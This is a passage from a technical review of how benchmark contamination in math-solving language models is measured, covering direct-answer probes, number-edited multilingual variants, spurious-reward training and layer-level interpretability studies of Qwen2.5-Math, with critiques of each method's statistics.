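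For DeepSeek-Math on MATH, m = (0.371 − 0.207) / (1 − 0.207), or about 21%. On GSM8K, m = (0.298 − 0.222) / (1 − 0.222), or about 10%. Both estimates are larger than the raw gap because the model would have solved some of the recalled problems anyway. The table also gives a stricter version of m, which uses the accuracy on paraphrases as S.

| Model | Problems | Recalled share, originals | Recalled share, paraphrases |
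|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | MATH, training | 21% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K, training | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen-Math | MATH, training | 28% | 18% |
| Qwen-Math | GSM8K, training | 19% | 13% |

The estimates are rough. If the two accuracies are independent, sampling error alone could put DeepSeek-Math's recalled share anywhere from about 15% to 26% on MATH and from 3% to 16% on GSM8K. On GSM1k, the formula gives the same model a recalled share of −7%, which is impossible and shows how far noise can move the result.

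Dividing m by S gives the chance that a correct direct answer was recalled. For DeepSeek-Math, this is about 56% on MATH and 33% on GSM8K. So a correct GSM8K answer was more likely computed than recalled, even though the problems came from a training split and the model wrote no steps.

Failure on the variant raises that figure only modestly. DeepSeek-Math got 149 of the 500 GSM8K originals right and 111 of the variants. A confidence score of 0.989 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0005, which would fit roughly 85 problems that it got right only in the original and 47 that it got right only in the variant. Recall of the original answer cannot explain those 47, where the new numbers or wording presumably happened to suit the model better. The original should happen to suit it better about as often, which would account for about 47 of the 85 and leave 38 for recall. By this estimate, a problem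 that the model solves in the original and fails in the variant has about a 45% chance of being a recalled answer, up from 33% for any correct answer.

Each of the formula's assumptions can fail. For one, recall may not always succeed. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from hidden states, notes in its review of earlier work that a model can store a benchmark item without using it. The formula counts only stored answers that the model used, so a low recalled share doesn't mean that few of the problems were in the training data. In the Omni-MATH experiment, training covered every problem in the contaminated half in six wordings, yet the formula gives a recalled share of only 10%.

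The recalled problems may also be unusually easy or hard. The gap equals m times the share of recalled problems that the model could not have computed. For DeepSeek-Math on MATH, the gap is 16.4 points, so m would be 33% if the model could have computed half of the problems it recalled, and 16% if it could have computed none. The estimate of 21% assumes that the recalled problems are typical.

The model might also sometimes give the memorized original answer to a changed problem that it could otherwise have solved. This would make c too low and m too high.

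### Whether the variants are harder

Harder variants would lower c in the same way. *ConStat* (2024), another contamination test, demonstrates the problem by making the original problems slightly easier, so that a simple comparison of averages falsely indicates contamination. ConStat corrects for this by using a group of reference models' scores on both sets to estimate the gap caused by difficulty. The Zero-CoT Probe has no such step. Lan and colleagues avoided reference models because it is hard to find one that is guaranteed to be uncontaminated.

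To check whether the variants were as hard as the originals, five students, three of them in PhD programmes, compared 100 pairs of problems from each benchmark. They judged 93 GSM8K pairs and 94 MATH pairs to be equally difficult. In the remaining pairs, they judged the variant harder slightly more often than the original (5 to 2 for GSM8K and 4 to 2 for MATH). However, only one student judged each pair, and two problems that look equally hard to a person may not be equally hard for a model that has to answer immediately.

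In the other check, Qwen-Math wrote out its steps and did as well on the variants as on the originals. Both scores were near 96%, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

The contaminated models are better evidence. Lan and colleagues made the variants for both halves of Omni-MATH by the same method, so any added difficulty should affect both. The gap between originals and variants was 8.6 points on the trained half and 1.5 on the other, leaving about 7 points for training to explain. In the Qwen3 experiment, the same subtraction leaves over 8 points. The Omni-MATH halves were not perfectly matched, with variant accuracy of 17.5% on one and 12.3% on the other. But a difference between the halves affects originals and variants alike, so it mostly cancels out. GSM1k is a similar control for the GSM8K training problems, since its variants, made in the same way, produced no consistent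 drop. The study has no such control for MATH, so the larger recalled shares there are less certain.

### Commercial models and public test splits

In an appendix, Lan and colleagues applied the method to the test split of GSM8K and to MATH-500, where nobody outside the companies knows what the models had seen. These are the accuracies for direct answers, with the confidence score for accuracy in brackets:

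| Model | GSM8K, originals | GSM8K, reference | MATH-500, originals | MATH-500, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.7% (0.855) | 53.0% | 38.0% (0.984) | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9% (0.550) | 53.7% | 39.6% (0.549) | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 29.7% (0.617) | 28.1% | 34.0% (0.520) | 32.4% |
| Qwen3 | 27.8% (0.501) | 27.1% | 29.4% (0.715) | 26.0% |

Lan and colleagues count GPT-4o as contaminated on both benchmarks. The evidence is fairly strong for MATH-500 but weaker for GSM8K, where the score of 0.855 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.015 and the appendix reports 24 such scores without correcting for the number of tests. The gap is also only 2.7 points, so slightly harder variants could explain much of it. Lan and colleagues at first took GPT-5.1's scores near 0.5 as a sign that OpenAI had filtered its training data more aggressively. In their October 2026 revision, they dropped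 that explanation and wrote that they have no independent evidence of the cause.

A commercial model might also do hidden reasoning before it gives its "direct" answer. The provider reported zero reasoning tokens for both GPT models in this setting, though outsiders can't verify those counts. Every GSM8K reply was a bare answer, averaging about 11 characters, as were 93% to 99% of MATH-500 replies. If GPT-5.1 had been reasoning secretly, it should have got far more than 55% of these grade-school problems right. Hidden reasoning would also shrink the gap, as written steps do, so it could conceal memorization but would not normally create a false alarm.

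On MATH-500, the scores give conflicting results for the two Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math has nearly the same accuracy on originals and variants, but its average probability for the correct first token is 0.356 on the originals and 0.269 on the variants, which gives a confidence score above 0.998. Qwen3 has almost the same gap (0.339 and 0.251). Partial memory could cause this gap by raising the probability of the correct answer without making it the most likely one. The gap could also arise because competition problems tend to have neat answers, and changing the numbers may produce less typical ones, to which any model would assign a lower probability.

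Separate evidence suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B has memorized much of MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, the model can complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, according to an earlier result cited in *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026). This kind of test can also produce false positives, because the end of a problem is sometimes predictable. When *How Much Is Left Matters* gave models the first 80% of recent competition problems, they completed 8.6% exactly, and 6.2% of those from 2026, which are newer than any of the models. But predictable endings can hardly explain 54.6%. If the math-tuned model in Lan and colleagues' audit has a similar memory of these texts, that memory seldom leads to a correct direct answer.

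### Contamination that leaves little trace

A contaminated model may learn methods from the benchmark and also use them on the variants. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well ten older detectors work on models that write long chains of thought in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from each of six benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger reasoning model. Average accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after the same training without benchmark questions.

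Wang and colleagues rated each detector by how often it ranks a question from training above an unseen one, where 50% is guessing. Several detectors worked at first. The best reached 89%, and a simple one that measures the probability the model assigns to its own response reached 75%. After further training with GRPO on clean problems, those two fell to 80% and 61%, but the contaminated model kept a 7-point advantage in accuracy, so it still benefited from having trained on the benchmark.

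They traced the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how much an unusual response can change the model in one update. When they removed it, the simple detector lost only 2 points. They conclude that clipping mostly suppresses unusual correct solutions, which are more common on unseen questions, and that the model's confidence on those questions then catches up with its confidence on the ones it trained on.

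Contamination was even harder to detect in models that could already reason well. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on benchmark questions with full chains of thought, and its average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. No detector scored above 63%. The model's confidence rose by about the same amount on seen and unseen questions, which they interpret as a sign that it had learned a way of reasoning rather than memorized particular solutions.

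The Zero-CoT Probe came later and was not among the ten. It has a clear advantage over them because it does not use the long responses whose probabilities GRPO evens out. Lan and colleagues' own contaminated models still showed a gap after GRPO. However, that stage reused the contaminated problems, so the result does not show what extended reinforcement learning on other problems would do to the gap.

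Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested how contaminated models perform on changed problems. They continued the pretraining of four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K test set mixed into the first 2 billion, and trained clean versions for comparison. By the end of pretraining, the contaminated models had almost no advantage left over the clean ones. Further training on the GSM8K training split, which contains none of the test problems, restored the advantage, to 2 to 4 points in most cases.

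After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models were better only on GSM8K. After GRPO, they were also somewhat better on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems that had not leaked, and this advantage was larger in the bigger models. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that it arose partly because the leaked problems were high-quality data in exactly the format of the evaluation. A comparison of originals with variants would miss the part of the advantage that carries over to the variants.

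A model can learn how to solve a problem from training data that doesn't contain the original. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes benchmark chat prompts that reappeared in other languages with changed numbers, including a puzzle about a short trip in which 500 metres had become 50. A model trained on such a copy would have no stored answer to the original problem, but it might well have learned the method for solving it.

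This is a serious weakness for auditing a benchmark, because a model can gain from contamination and still pass the Zero-CoT Probe. But the test correctly excludes gains that carry over to number-changed problems if the question is only whether an answer was recalled or computed, since applying a learned method to new numbers counts as computing.

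## One edited number in eleven languages: does the old answer come back?

A model can fail a number-changed variant for many reasons, but giving the original problem's answer, such as 160 for Emily's notebooks, points to recall. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happened, using MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages.

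Liu and colleagues tested models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 models on written reasoning from its much larger R1 model. These models normally reason at length in a marked block before they answer. To get direct answers, Liu and colleagues left the block empty and began the reply with "The answer is:" in the language of the question. In English, French and Chinese, about 20% of single tries were correct. They attribute this mainly to latent reasoning, meaning computation in the hidden states that the model does not write down. But a model could also give correct direct answers by recalling memorized ones, so they added a check.

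### The edit and the paraphrase

For each model and language, the check used only problems that the model had answered correctly at least once in ten direct tries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded one copy of each problem without changing any numbers. In a second copy, a program raised one whole number by 1 or 2 (or one decimal by a similarly small amount) and left the rest of the text unchanged. The program skipped years, fractions and ordinals such as "3rd".

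The models had ten tries at each copy. An edited problem counted as a match if any try gave the original answer, and a paraphrase counted as correct if any try gave the right answer. Because the edit keeps nearly all the wording, a model that has memorized the problem has a good chance of recalling it.

Here are the results for five of the languages. Each cell gives the 7B, 14B and 32B models in that order.

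| Language | Old answer returns, direct | Old answer returns, written steps | Paraphrase correct, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31 / 27 / 32% | 25 / 16 / 20% | 70 / 86 / 81% |
| Chinese | 33 / 29 / 28% | 16 / 13 / 19% | 74 / 72 / 91% |
| Japanese | 51 / 43 / 47% | 32 / 28 / 26% | 64 / 75 / 85% |
| Swahili | 52 / 47 / 37% | 19 / 22 / 22% | 45 / 55 / 83% |
| Telugu | 40 / 39 / 33% | 17 / 12 / 18% | 58 / 63 / 76% |

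Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized some answers but largely recompute them.

### How much of the 30% is recall

Some of the edits did not change the answer. Gemini gave the same answer before and after the edit for 7% to 10% of the English problems, depending on which model's selection Liu and colleagues used. When an edit leaves the answer unchanged, a model that computes it correctly still counts as returning the old one.

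Allowing ten tries also inflates the match rate. If the model were equally likely to give the old answer on every problem, a 3.5% chance per try would be enough to produce a 30% match rate. That rate could also come from a minority of problems where the model gives the old answer every time, which would be much better evidence of recall.

The rate with written steps gives a rough baseline. Subtracting it leaves an excess of 6 points for the 7B model in English, 11 for the 14B and 12 for the 32B. The baseline may be too high, because models can also recall answers when they write out their steps. Huang and colleagues, whose edits always changed the answer, found that models sometimes still ended a written solution with the original problem's result. The baseline may also be too low, because direct answers are wrong more often, so more of them could match the old answer by chance.

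The second problem is probably more serious, because the edits are so small. Raising the 80 in Jack's problem to 81 changes the answer from 160 to 162. A model that estimates the result could easily say 160 in one of ten tries without having memorized anything.

The selection makes this more likely. Suppose a model guesses numbers around 160 for Jack's problem, and 15% of its guesses are exactly 160. It has an 80% chance of getting the problem right at least once in ten tries, so the problem will probably pass the selection. If the edit barely changes the model's guesses, 160 again has about an 80% chance of appearing, and the check will count it as a returned answer.

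A better control would reverse the roles of the two problems. It would take edited problems that the model answers correctly within ten tries and count how often the model gives the *new* answer to the *original* problem. Nobody had published the edited problems, so those matches could not come from recall. If the model gave old answers to edited problems much more often than it gave new answers to original ones, guessing would no longer be a good explanation.

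In a related test, *MatheMagic* (2025) gives models arithmetic with altered rules and counts how often they answer as if the normal rules still applied. They did so more often than its chance baseline would explain. However, a model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic hasn't necessarily memorized the answer to any particular question. The smallest model also reverted most often at the point where it made the fewest formatting errors, so part of the change in its rate may reflect more readable answers.

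### Whether the models found the new answer

A model that doesn't give the old answer may still not have found the new one. For the edited version of Jack's problem, a wrong answer of 150 counts as evidence of recomputation just as much as the correct 162 does. Liu and colleagues do not report how often their models got the new answers right, which would be the most direct evidence for the claim that the models largely recompute. Their appendix compares only Gemini's answers before and after the edit.

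The edit can also produce a fractional answer. This happens with three of the six ways to raise one of Jack's three numbers by 1 or 2. With 7 books, for example, the average is about 137.14 pages per book. A model that tends to give whole-number answers may do worse on such a problem for reasons unrelated to memory.

Other results do suggest that these models can compute some of the answers. Qwen2.5-Math, a related model, solved a third of Lan and colleagues' number-changed GSM8K problems without written steps. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the three R1 models themselves, with written steps, on problems that state the original answer and ask for one of the original numbers. Jack's problem would then give 6 books that average 160 pages, at 80 pages to the inch, and ask for the thickness of the stack. The 32B model got 84.2% of the original MGSM problems right and 87.4%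 of the reversed ones, and the smaller models' scores changed by less than 3 points.

Zhao and colleagues found that some models also gave the original answer to a reversed problem. They read this as a sign of memorization, but the reversed problem contains that answer, so a model could have copied it from the question. In the check by Liu and colleagues, the question normally doesn't contain the original answer, so a model that gives it is more likely to be recalling it.

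The R1 models did far worse on translated problems from AIME, an American competition for high-school students, unless they could write out most of their reasoning. This is consistent with the models computing their answers, because a harder problem needs more steps but its answer is no harder to memorize. It is also consistent with the models recalling answers, because the AIME problems were from 2024 and 2025, while GSM8K had been public since 2021 and the models had probably seen it more often.

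Liu and colleagues call the match rate an upper bound on memorization, because some edits leave the answer unchanged. But a model that recalls 160 for Jack's exact numbers may compute or guess once one of them changes, so the models may have recalled more of the original answers than the rate suggests.

The paraphrases do not settle the question either. Liu and colleagues take the high accuracy on them as evidence of genuine reasoning, but Lan and colleagues found that models can still recall answers when problems are reworded. It is also unclear whether 81% is a drop at all, because the check started from problems that a model had got right at least once in ten tries, and a second set of ten tries on the *same* wording would not reach 100%. A problem with a 5% chance of success per try has a 40% chance of passing the selection, and only a 40% chance of passing again. Ten more tries on the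 unchanged problems would have provided the missing comparison.

### Why the rate is higher in Swahili

When answering directly in the six high-resource languages (those with the most training data), the 7B model gave the old answer on an average of 34% of problems, the 14B on 31% and the 32B on 30%. In Swahili and Telugu, the two low-resource languages, the averages were 46%, 43% and 35%. When the models wrote out their steps, the two groups of languages were much closer, with all averages between 17% and 23%.

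Recall doesn't explain this pattern well. Models have probably seen GSM8K problems far more often in English than in Swahili, so recall should produce a higher rate in English. If a Swahili translation could trigger an answer stored from the English original, the rates might be similar, but there is still no obvious reason for Swahili's to be higher.

Guessing is a better explanation. Averaged over all the points where Liu and colleagues cut off its reasoning, the 7B model's accuracy was about 10% in Swahili and 52% in English, so relatively few Swahili problems can have passed the selection. Luck probably played a larger part in those that did. Problems with small answers are the easiest to guess, and 38 of the 250 have a single-digit answer. The selections also differ by language, so the English and Swahili rates describe different sets of problems.

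Japanese, which Liu and colleagues class as mid-resource, has a high rate partly because more of the Japanese edits apparently left the correct answer unchanged. Gemini's answer stayed the same for 15% to 16% of the edited Japanese problems, compared with at most 10% in English.

Two larger datasets also change the numbers in several languages, but they measure how often models reach the new answer when they write out their steps. *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) uses templates made from 248 of the 250 MGSM problems in nine languages, and reports larger drops in accuracy in low-resource languages. But in Swahili, the only low-resource language that both studies tested, accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 points across the ten models in the main results, compared with 7.1 in English. Much of the drop may come from harder arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 13.7 points in English,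 and a judge model found arithmetic errors in 14.8% of its answers to the changed problems.

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, translated 100 GSM-Symbolic templates into 14 other languages. They found no relation between the size of the drop and the amount of web text in a language. The drop was smallest in English, at 1.7 points, which is within the margin of error of zero, and was 5.5 points in Russian. Native speakers made the translations for this dataset and adapted the names, currencies and units, so memorized wording is unlikely to explain the drops in the other languages. Harder numbers or recall that carries over from English could explain them.

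### Following the final answer through the layers

Liu and colleagues also used the logit lens to record the rank of the correct answer's first token at each layer of the models. Within each model, the rank changed across the layers in much the same way in every language. In the larger models, the correct token already ranked high in the middle layers.

Liu and colleagues also compared the hidden states for each translated problem with those for its English version. The states were more similar for high-resource languages, largely regardless of whether the model got the answer right. They conclude that the models reason along a shared, English-centred pathway.

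However, recall could produce the same results. A model that has memorized 160 has to raise that answer's score before the last layer, just as a model that divides 960 by 6 does. If the model stored the answer from English training data, it might also use English-like hidden states to reach it from a translated problem. Recall and computation differ in what happens before the answer appears, but this analysis tracks only the answer.

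Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so for Jack's problem the lens would follow only the 1 of 160. That is also the first digit of 162, the answer after the edit from 80 to 81. An edit that changed the answer's first digit would allow a better test, because the lens could then follow both the old and new answers on the edited problem. If the old answer led in the middle layers and the new one overtook it later, that would suggest that the model had recalled the old answer and computed the new one.

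Even then, a researcher who saw the new answer rise in rank would also need to track an intermediate value, such as the total number of pages in Jack's stack, to tell how the model had produced that answer.

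## Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500: looking for retrieval inside the model

Recall should be easiest to find inside a model that has clearly memorized a benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's memorization of MATH-500 is well documented, and one group of researchers claims to have found the layers that retrieve the answers.

### Completing questions from their first words

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut problems short and let models continue the text. One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only the first 40% of the text, which stops before 2^24 appears, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, worked through it and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors.

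The table shows how often the models completed a problem word for word.

| Model | Benchmark | First 80% given | First 60% given | First 40% given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MinervaMath | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
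| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-Math completed none of their problems when 40% of the text was missing, which confirms that its 54.6% completion rate on MATH-500 comes almost entirely from memory.

Wu and colleagues also found that, given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math produced a continuation containing the correct answer for 53.6% of MATH-500 problems but only 2.0% of LiveMathBench problems. This is weaker evidence of recalled answers than it looks, because the model wrote out a solution before answering in the responses they inspected. Once it has reproduced the missing text, it can solve the problem like any other. Lan and colleagues' audit also suggested that remembering a problem's text seldom leads to a correct direct answer.

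### Why worthless rewards raised the scores

Reinforcement learning on math problems normally rewards correct final answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced those rewards with useless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a separate set of problems and tested it on MATH-500, where it started at 49.4%. Correct rewards added 29.1 points. Rewarding wrong answers added 24.1 points, random rewards 21.4, and rewarding any answer in a box 13.8. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing or got worse with the useless rewards.

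Random rewards contain no information about the right answers, so whatever raised the model's score must already have been in the model. GRPO compares each solution with others to the same problem, so random rewards raise a solution's probability as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues think that clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of an update, upsets this balance in favour of outputs that were already likely.

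Wu and colleagues give an example with a clipping limit of 20%. If a token's probability falls by more than that, clipping leaves a net push back up, and if it rises by more than that, a net push down. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02, so only the upward push can apply. A token at 0.5 can cross either limit, so it has no such advantage.

Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this mechanism in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and accuracy often rose without it. Shao and colleagues had also seen accuracy rise in some runs without clipping and fall in others, and they attributed both results to chance.

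The training could have strengthened either memorized solutions or useful habits. Shao and colleagues favour the habits explanation, and their main example is writing Python code without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, and was right in 60.9% of those but only 28.0% of the rest. Training with useless rewards raised the share of responses with code to 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. In a blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports a gain of 19.4 points from a prompt unrelated to the task.

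Wu and colleagues favour memory as the explanation. They repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which the model cannot have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. However, these expressions are not closely comparable to MATH-500 problems. A bare expression leaves little choice of method, so a better habit would help less, and the answers are numbers like 8586.00036544592.

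*Spurious Rewards* reports a more natural comparison, between AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Random rewards raised the model's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, some of which it had memorized. On the 2025 problems, rewards that weren't based on correct answers changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This fits the explanation that the gains came from memorized answers, but each year has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain is about three problems.

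Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot be the whole explanation, because random rewards also helped models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 before its training collapsed. But they describe both that model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500, so the result is a poor test. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) has a cleaner example, in which useless rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task.

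### Which questions count as leaked

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorized answers inside the model. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on useless rewards. They labelled a question leaked if only the trained version got it right, and stable if both did. They used MATH-500 and MinervaMath as contaminated benchmarks, LiveMathBench as a clean one, and Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B as comparison models.

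Labeling these answers as leaked assumes that the model gained them through recall, but a model's answers can go from wrong to right in other ways. The original model was unusually sensitive to its prompt. Wu and colleagues found that it did much better without the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is in a conversation. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to that level. Without the template, it correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of their text. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt and the complete problems.

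Chandak, Goel and Prabhu have also questioned the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers. These scores could be too low because the scoring program misses correct answers outside the expected box. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) found that such misses accounted for most of the reported gain on several multiple-choice benchmarks, but almost none on MATH-500, where models boxed nearly all their answers before and after training. Lyu's models were trained on genuine rewards, but the result still makes scoring an unlikely explanation here. A better style of solution remains a likely one.

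The choice of benchmarks is another problem. Yan and colleagues selected MinervaMath partly because its scores changed so much, yet Qwen2.5-Math and Llama could complete hardly any of its questions from partial text. Some LiveMathBench answers also went from wrong to right. Because the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, Yan and colleagues attribute those gains to formatting and existing abilities. That explanation could also apply to many MATH-500 questions that they count as leaked.

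### Answers become likelier as questions become less likely

Yan and colleagues' first result concerns perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. An answer's perplexity is the reciprocal of its all-token score in the Zero-CoT Probe, so a score of 0.65 means a perplexity of about 1.5.

As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. On LiveMathBench, the perplexity of the answers stayed high. Yan and colleagues conclude that Qwen was forming a shortcut from question to memorized answer and losing some of its general ability to model language.

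This part of the study comes closest to testing recall directly, because it measures the answer's perplexity right after the question, with no written steps in between. But GRPO trains a model on its responses, not on the questions, so nothing in the training keeps its predictions of question text accurate. Correct answers should also become more probable in any model that gets better at the benchmark. The controls don't rule out this explanation, because Llama and OLMo did not get better and the trained Qwen model solved only 21% of LiveMathBench in one test. Testing variants of the problems with changed numbers would be more informative, because if the model was retrieving stored answers, perplexity should fall for the original answers but not for the new ones.

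### From a difference between models to a set of layers

In each layer of these models, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Interpretability researchers often treat MLPs as the place where a model stores facts.

Yan and colleagues patched activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this recovered. Patching the MLPs recovered far more than patching attention. Recovery was high from the early layers up to layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama and OLMo showed no similar pattern. Yan and colleagues propose that layers 18 to 20, which they call the "functional anchor", trigger retrieval, and that the later layers, which they call "structural adapters", adjust the model's internal representation to fit the retrieved signal.

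The patching results alone do not single out layers 18 to 20, because recovery was also high in earlier layers. The patch described earlier for Jack's stack of books used two runs of one model on different numbers, while this experiment used two different models on the same question. Comparing two models can show where training changed the model, but the change could be better retrieval, better arithmetic or a preference for Python.

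To study the later layers, Yan and colleagues disabled parts of each MLP and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For two of the three weight matrices, the effect peaked at layers 21 and 22 in Qwen but grew steadily with depth in Llama. They interpreted the peak as the place where training had changed the weights most. But the measurement shows how much a layer affects the output, and that effect can be large even if training didn't change the layer.

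They also compared the hidden states for leaked and stable questions. The two groups moved apart fastest at layers 18 to 20, and a probe distinguished them best at layer 20. But the stable questions are those the model got right even before training, so they are probably easier, and the probe may have learned to detect difficulty rather than leakage.

Qwen3-8B appears to have memorized some of the same material, but its patching results looked like those of Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues suggest that its contamination was weaker.

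### An answer that appears at layer 19

The most direct evidence of retrieval comes from the logit lens. Yan and colleagues used a MATH-500 question that gives the solution to −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 as a < x < b and asks for a + b. They sampled two responses from the trained model, one ending in the correct answer, 4, and the other in 3.

In the correct response, a signal for the answer first appeared in the MLP at layer 19. It faded at layers 21 and 22, and then the MLP at layer 23 strongly favoured 4. In the incorrect response, the signal at layer 19 was weaker, but the MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still favoured 4. Yan and colleagues infer that the MLPs store the answer and that the strength of the earlier signal determines whether the model retrieves it.

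The two responses, which the paper prints in full, suggest a simpler explanation. In the correct one, the model derives −1 < x < 5 and writes that −1 + 5 = 4. It then writes a Python program and an imagined output of 4 before giving its final answer. By that point it could copy the 4. Even when it first wrote 4, it only had to add −1 and 5.

In the incorrect response, the program adds 1 to the lower bound but not to the upper one. This gives bounds of −1 and 4, and the imagined output is 3. The final answer follows from this faulty working, as we would expect if the model computed it. The late signal for 4 could have come from the upper bound in this response or from the −4 in the question.

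Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in two more questions. One is to find x when 2^8 = 4^x, and the other is to find the greatest number of pencils that could be left over after sharing them equally among three bags. Both have single-digit answers, and both written solutions reach the answer before the final line. In Llama and OLMo, the answer appeared only in the last few layers, but the printed examples for those models use different questions, so the difference may come from the questions rather than the models.

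Changing the numbers would make this a much better test. With −6 in place of −4 and 2 in place of 8, the solution is −2 < x < 2 and the answer is 0. No 4 appears in the question or in the standard working. If the lens still showed a 4 at layer 19, recall would be the natural explanation.

The model should also have to answer directly, so it has no written result to copy. Even then, researchers would also need to track the intermediate values −1 and 5, because models compute in their middle layers too. Yan and colleagues did not do this.

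### Resetting the layers

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the trained model needs these layers. They reset the MLP weights in some layers to their values before training, or kept the trained weights only in those layers and reset the others. The table gives accuracy on the leaked questions.

| Version of the model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Trained on useless rewards | 98% | 88% |
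| Trained, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Only layers 21–22 trained | 80% | 32% |
| Only layers 18–20 trained | – | 42% |
| Only layers 18–22 trained | – | 46% |

The first row is the most surprising because the original model got 78% of the MATH-500 questions right, even though these are supposed to be questions it got wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute this to contamination that was already active before training. A difference in prompting or sampling between the two tests would also explain it. In either case, the original model could already answer most of the questions labeled as unlocked by training.

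Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500, so those layers contribute to the gain. The evidence that they matter more than layers 21 and 22 is weaker. Every percentage in the table is even, which is consistent with 50 questions per benchmark. If so, the two resets differ by only three correct answers on each benchmark. In the main experiment, the researchers also didn't reset three layers elsewhere in the network for comparison.

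Layers 18 to 22 do not produce the gain by themselves either. With trained weights only in those layers, the model scored 46% on MinervaMath, below the original model's 50%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the two groups of layers work together, but this result suggests much of the gain depends on other layers too.

Accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70% under every reset, which Yan and colleagues take as evidence that the layers hold leaked answers and not general skills. But in their appendix, the resets did affect the stable questions on LiveMathBench, whereas the stable questions on the contaminated benchmarks had hardly changed. They attribute this to differences between the two groups of questions. If such differences can reverse the result on a clean benchmark, they could also produce it on a contaminated one.

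### Turning neurons up and down

Yan and colleagues also selected ten neurons in a layer and multiplied their activity by a fixed factor. At layer 18, suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. They saw no consistent effect on LiveMathBench.

These changes are difficult to interpret because of how the neurons were selected. The researchers supplied the correct answer and favoured neurons that were active on the question and promoted that answer's tokens. Amplifying such neurons could raise accuracy whether or not the model had memorized the answer. In a sweep over all 28 layers, scores ranged from 32.5% to 57.5% in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 questions per setting. The sweep is therefore too noisy to confirm an effect of 4 points.

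One response from this experiment does look like recall. The question asks for an infinite sum involving Fibonacci numbers, which equals 2. The model normally got it wrong, but got it right when the researchers tripled the activity of the selected neurons. It wrote a program and a made-up list of partial sums, which passed 2 at the sixth term and reached 2.519 by the twentieth, then concluded that the sums approach 2. The correct answer contradicts this working, so it is hard to explain as computation. However, the researchers had amplified neurons chosen partly because they promote a 2, so the answer may have come from the intervention rather than from memory.

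Yan and colleagues also built a more selective version for auditing benchmarks. A probe at layer 19 scores each question, and the system halves the activity of 50 neurons only if the score is high. The probe flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the intervention turned 19 correct answers into wrong ones (p = 0.000004). It flagged no questions in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, and accuracy there did not change.

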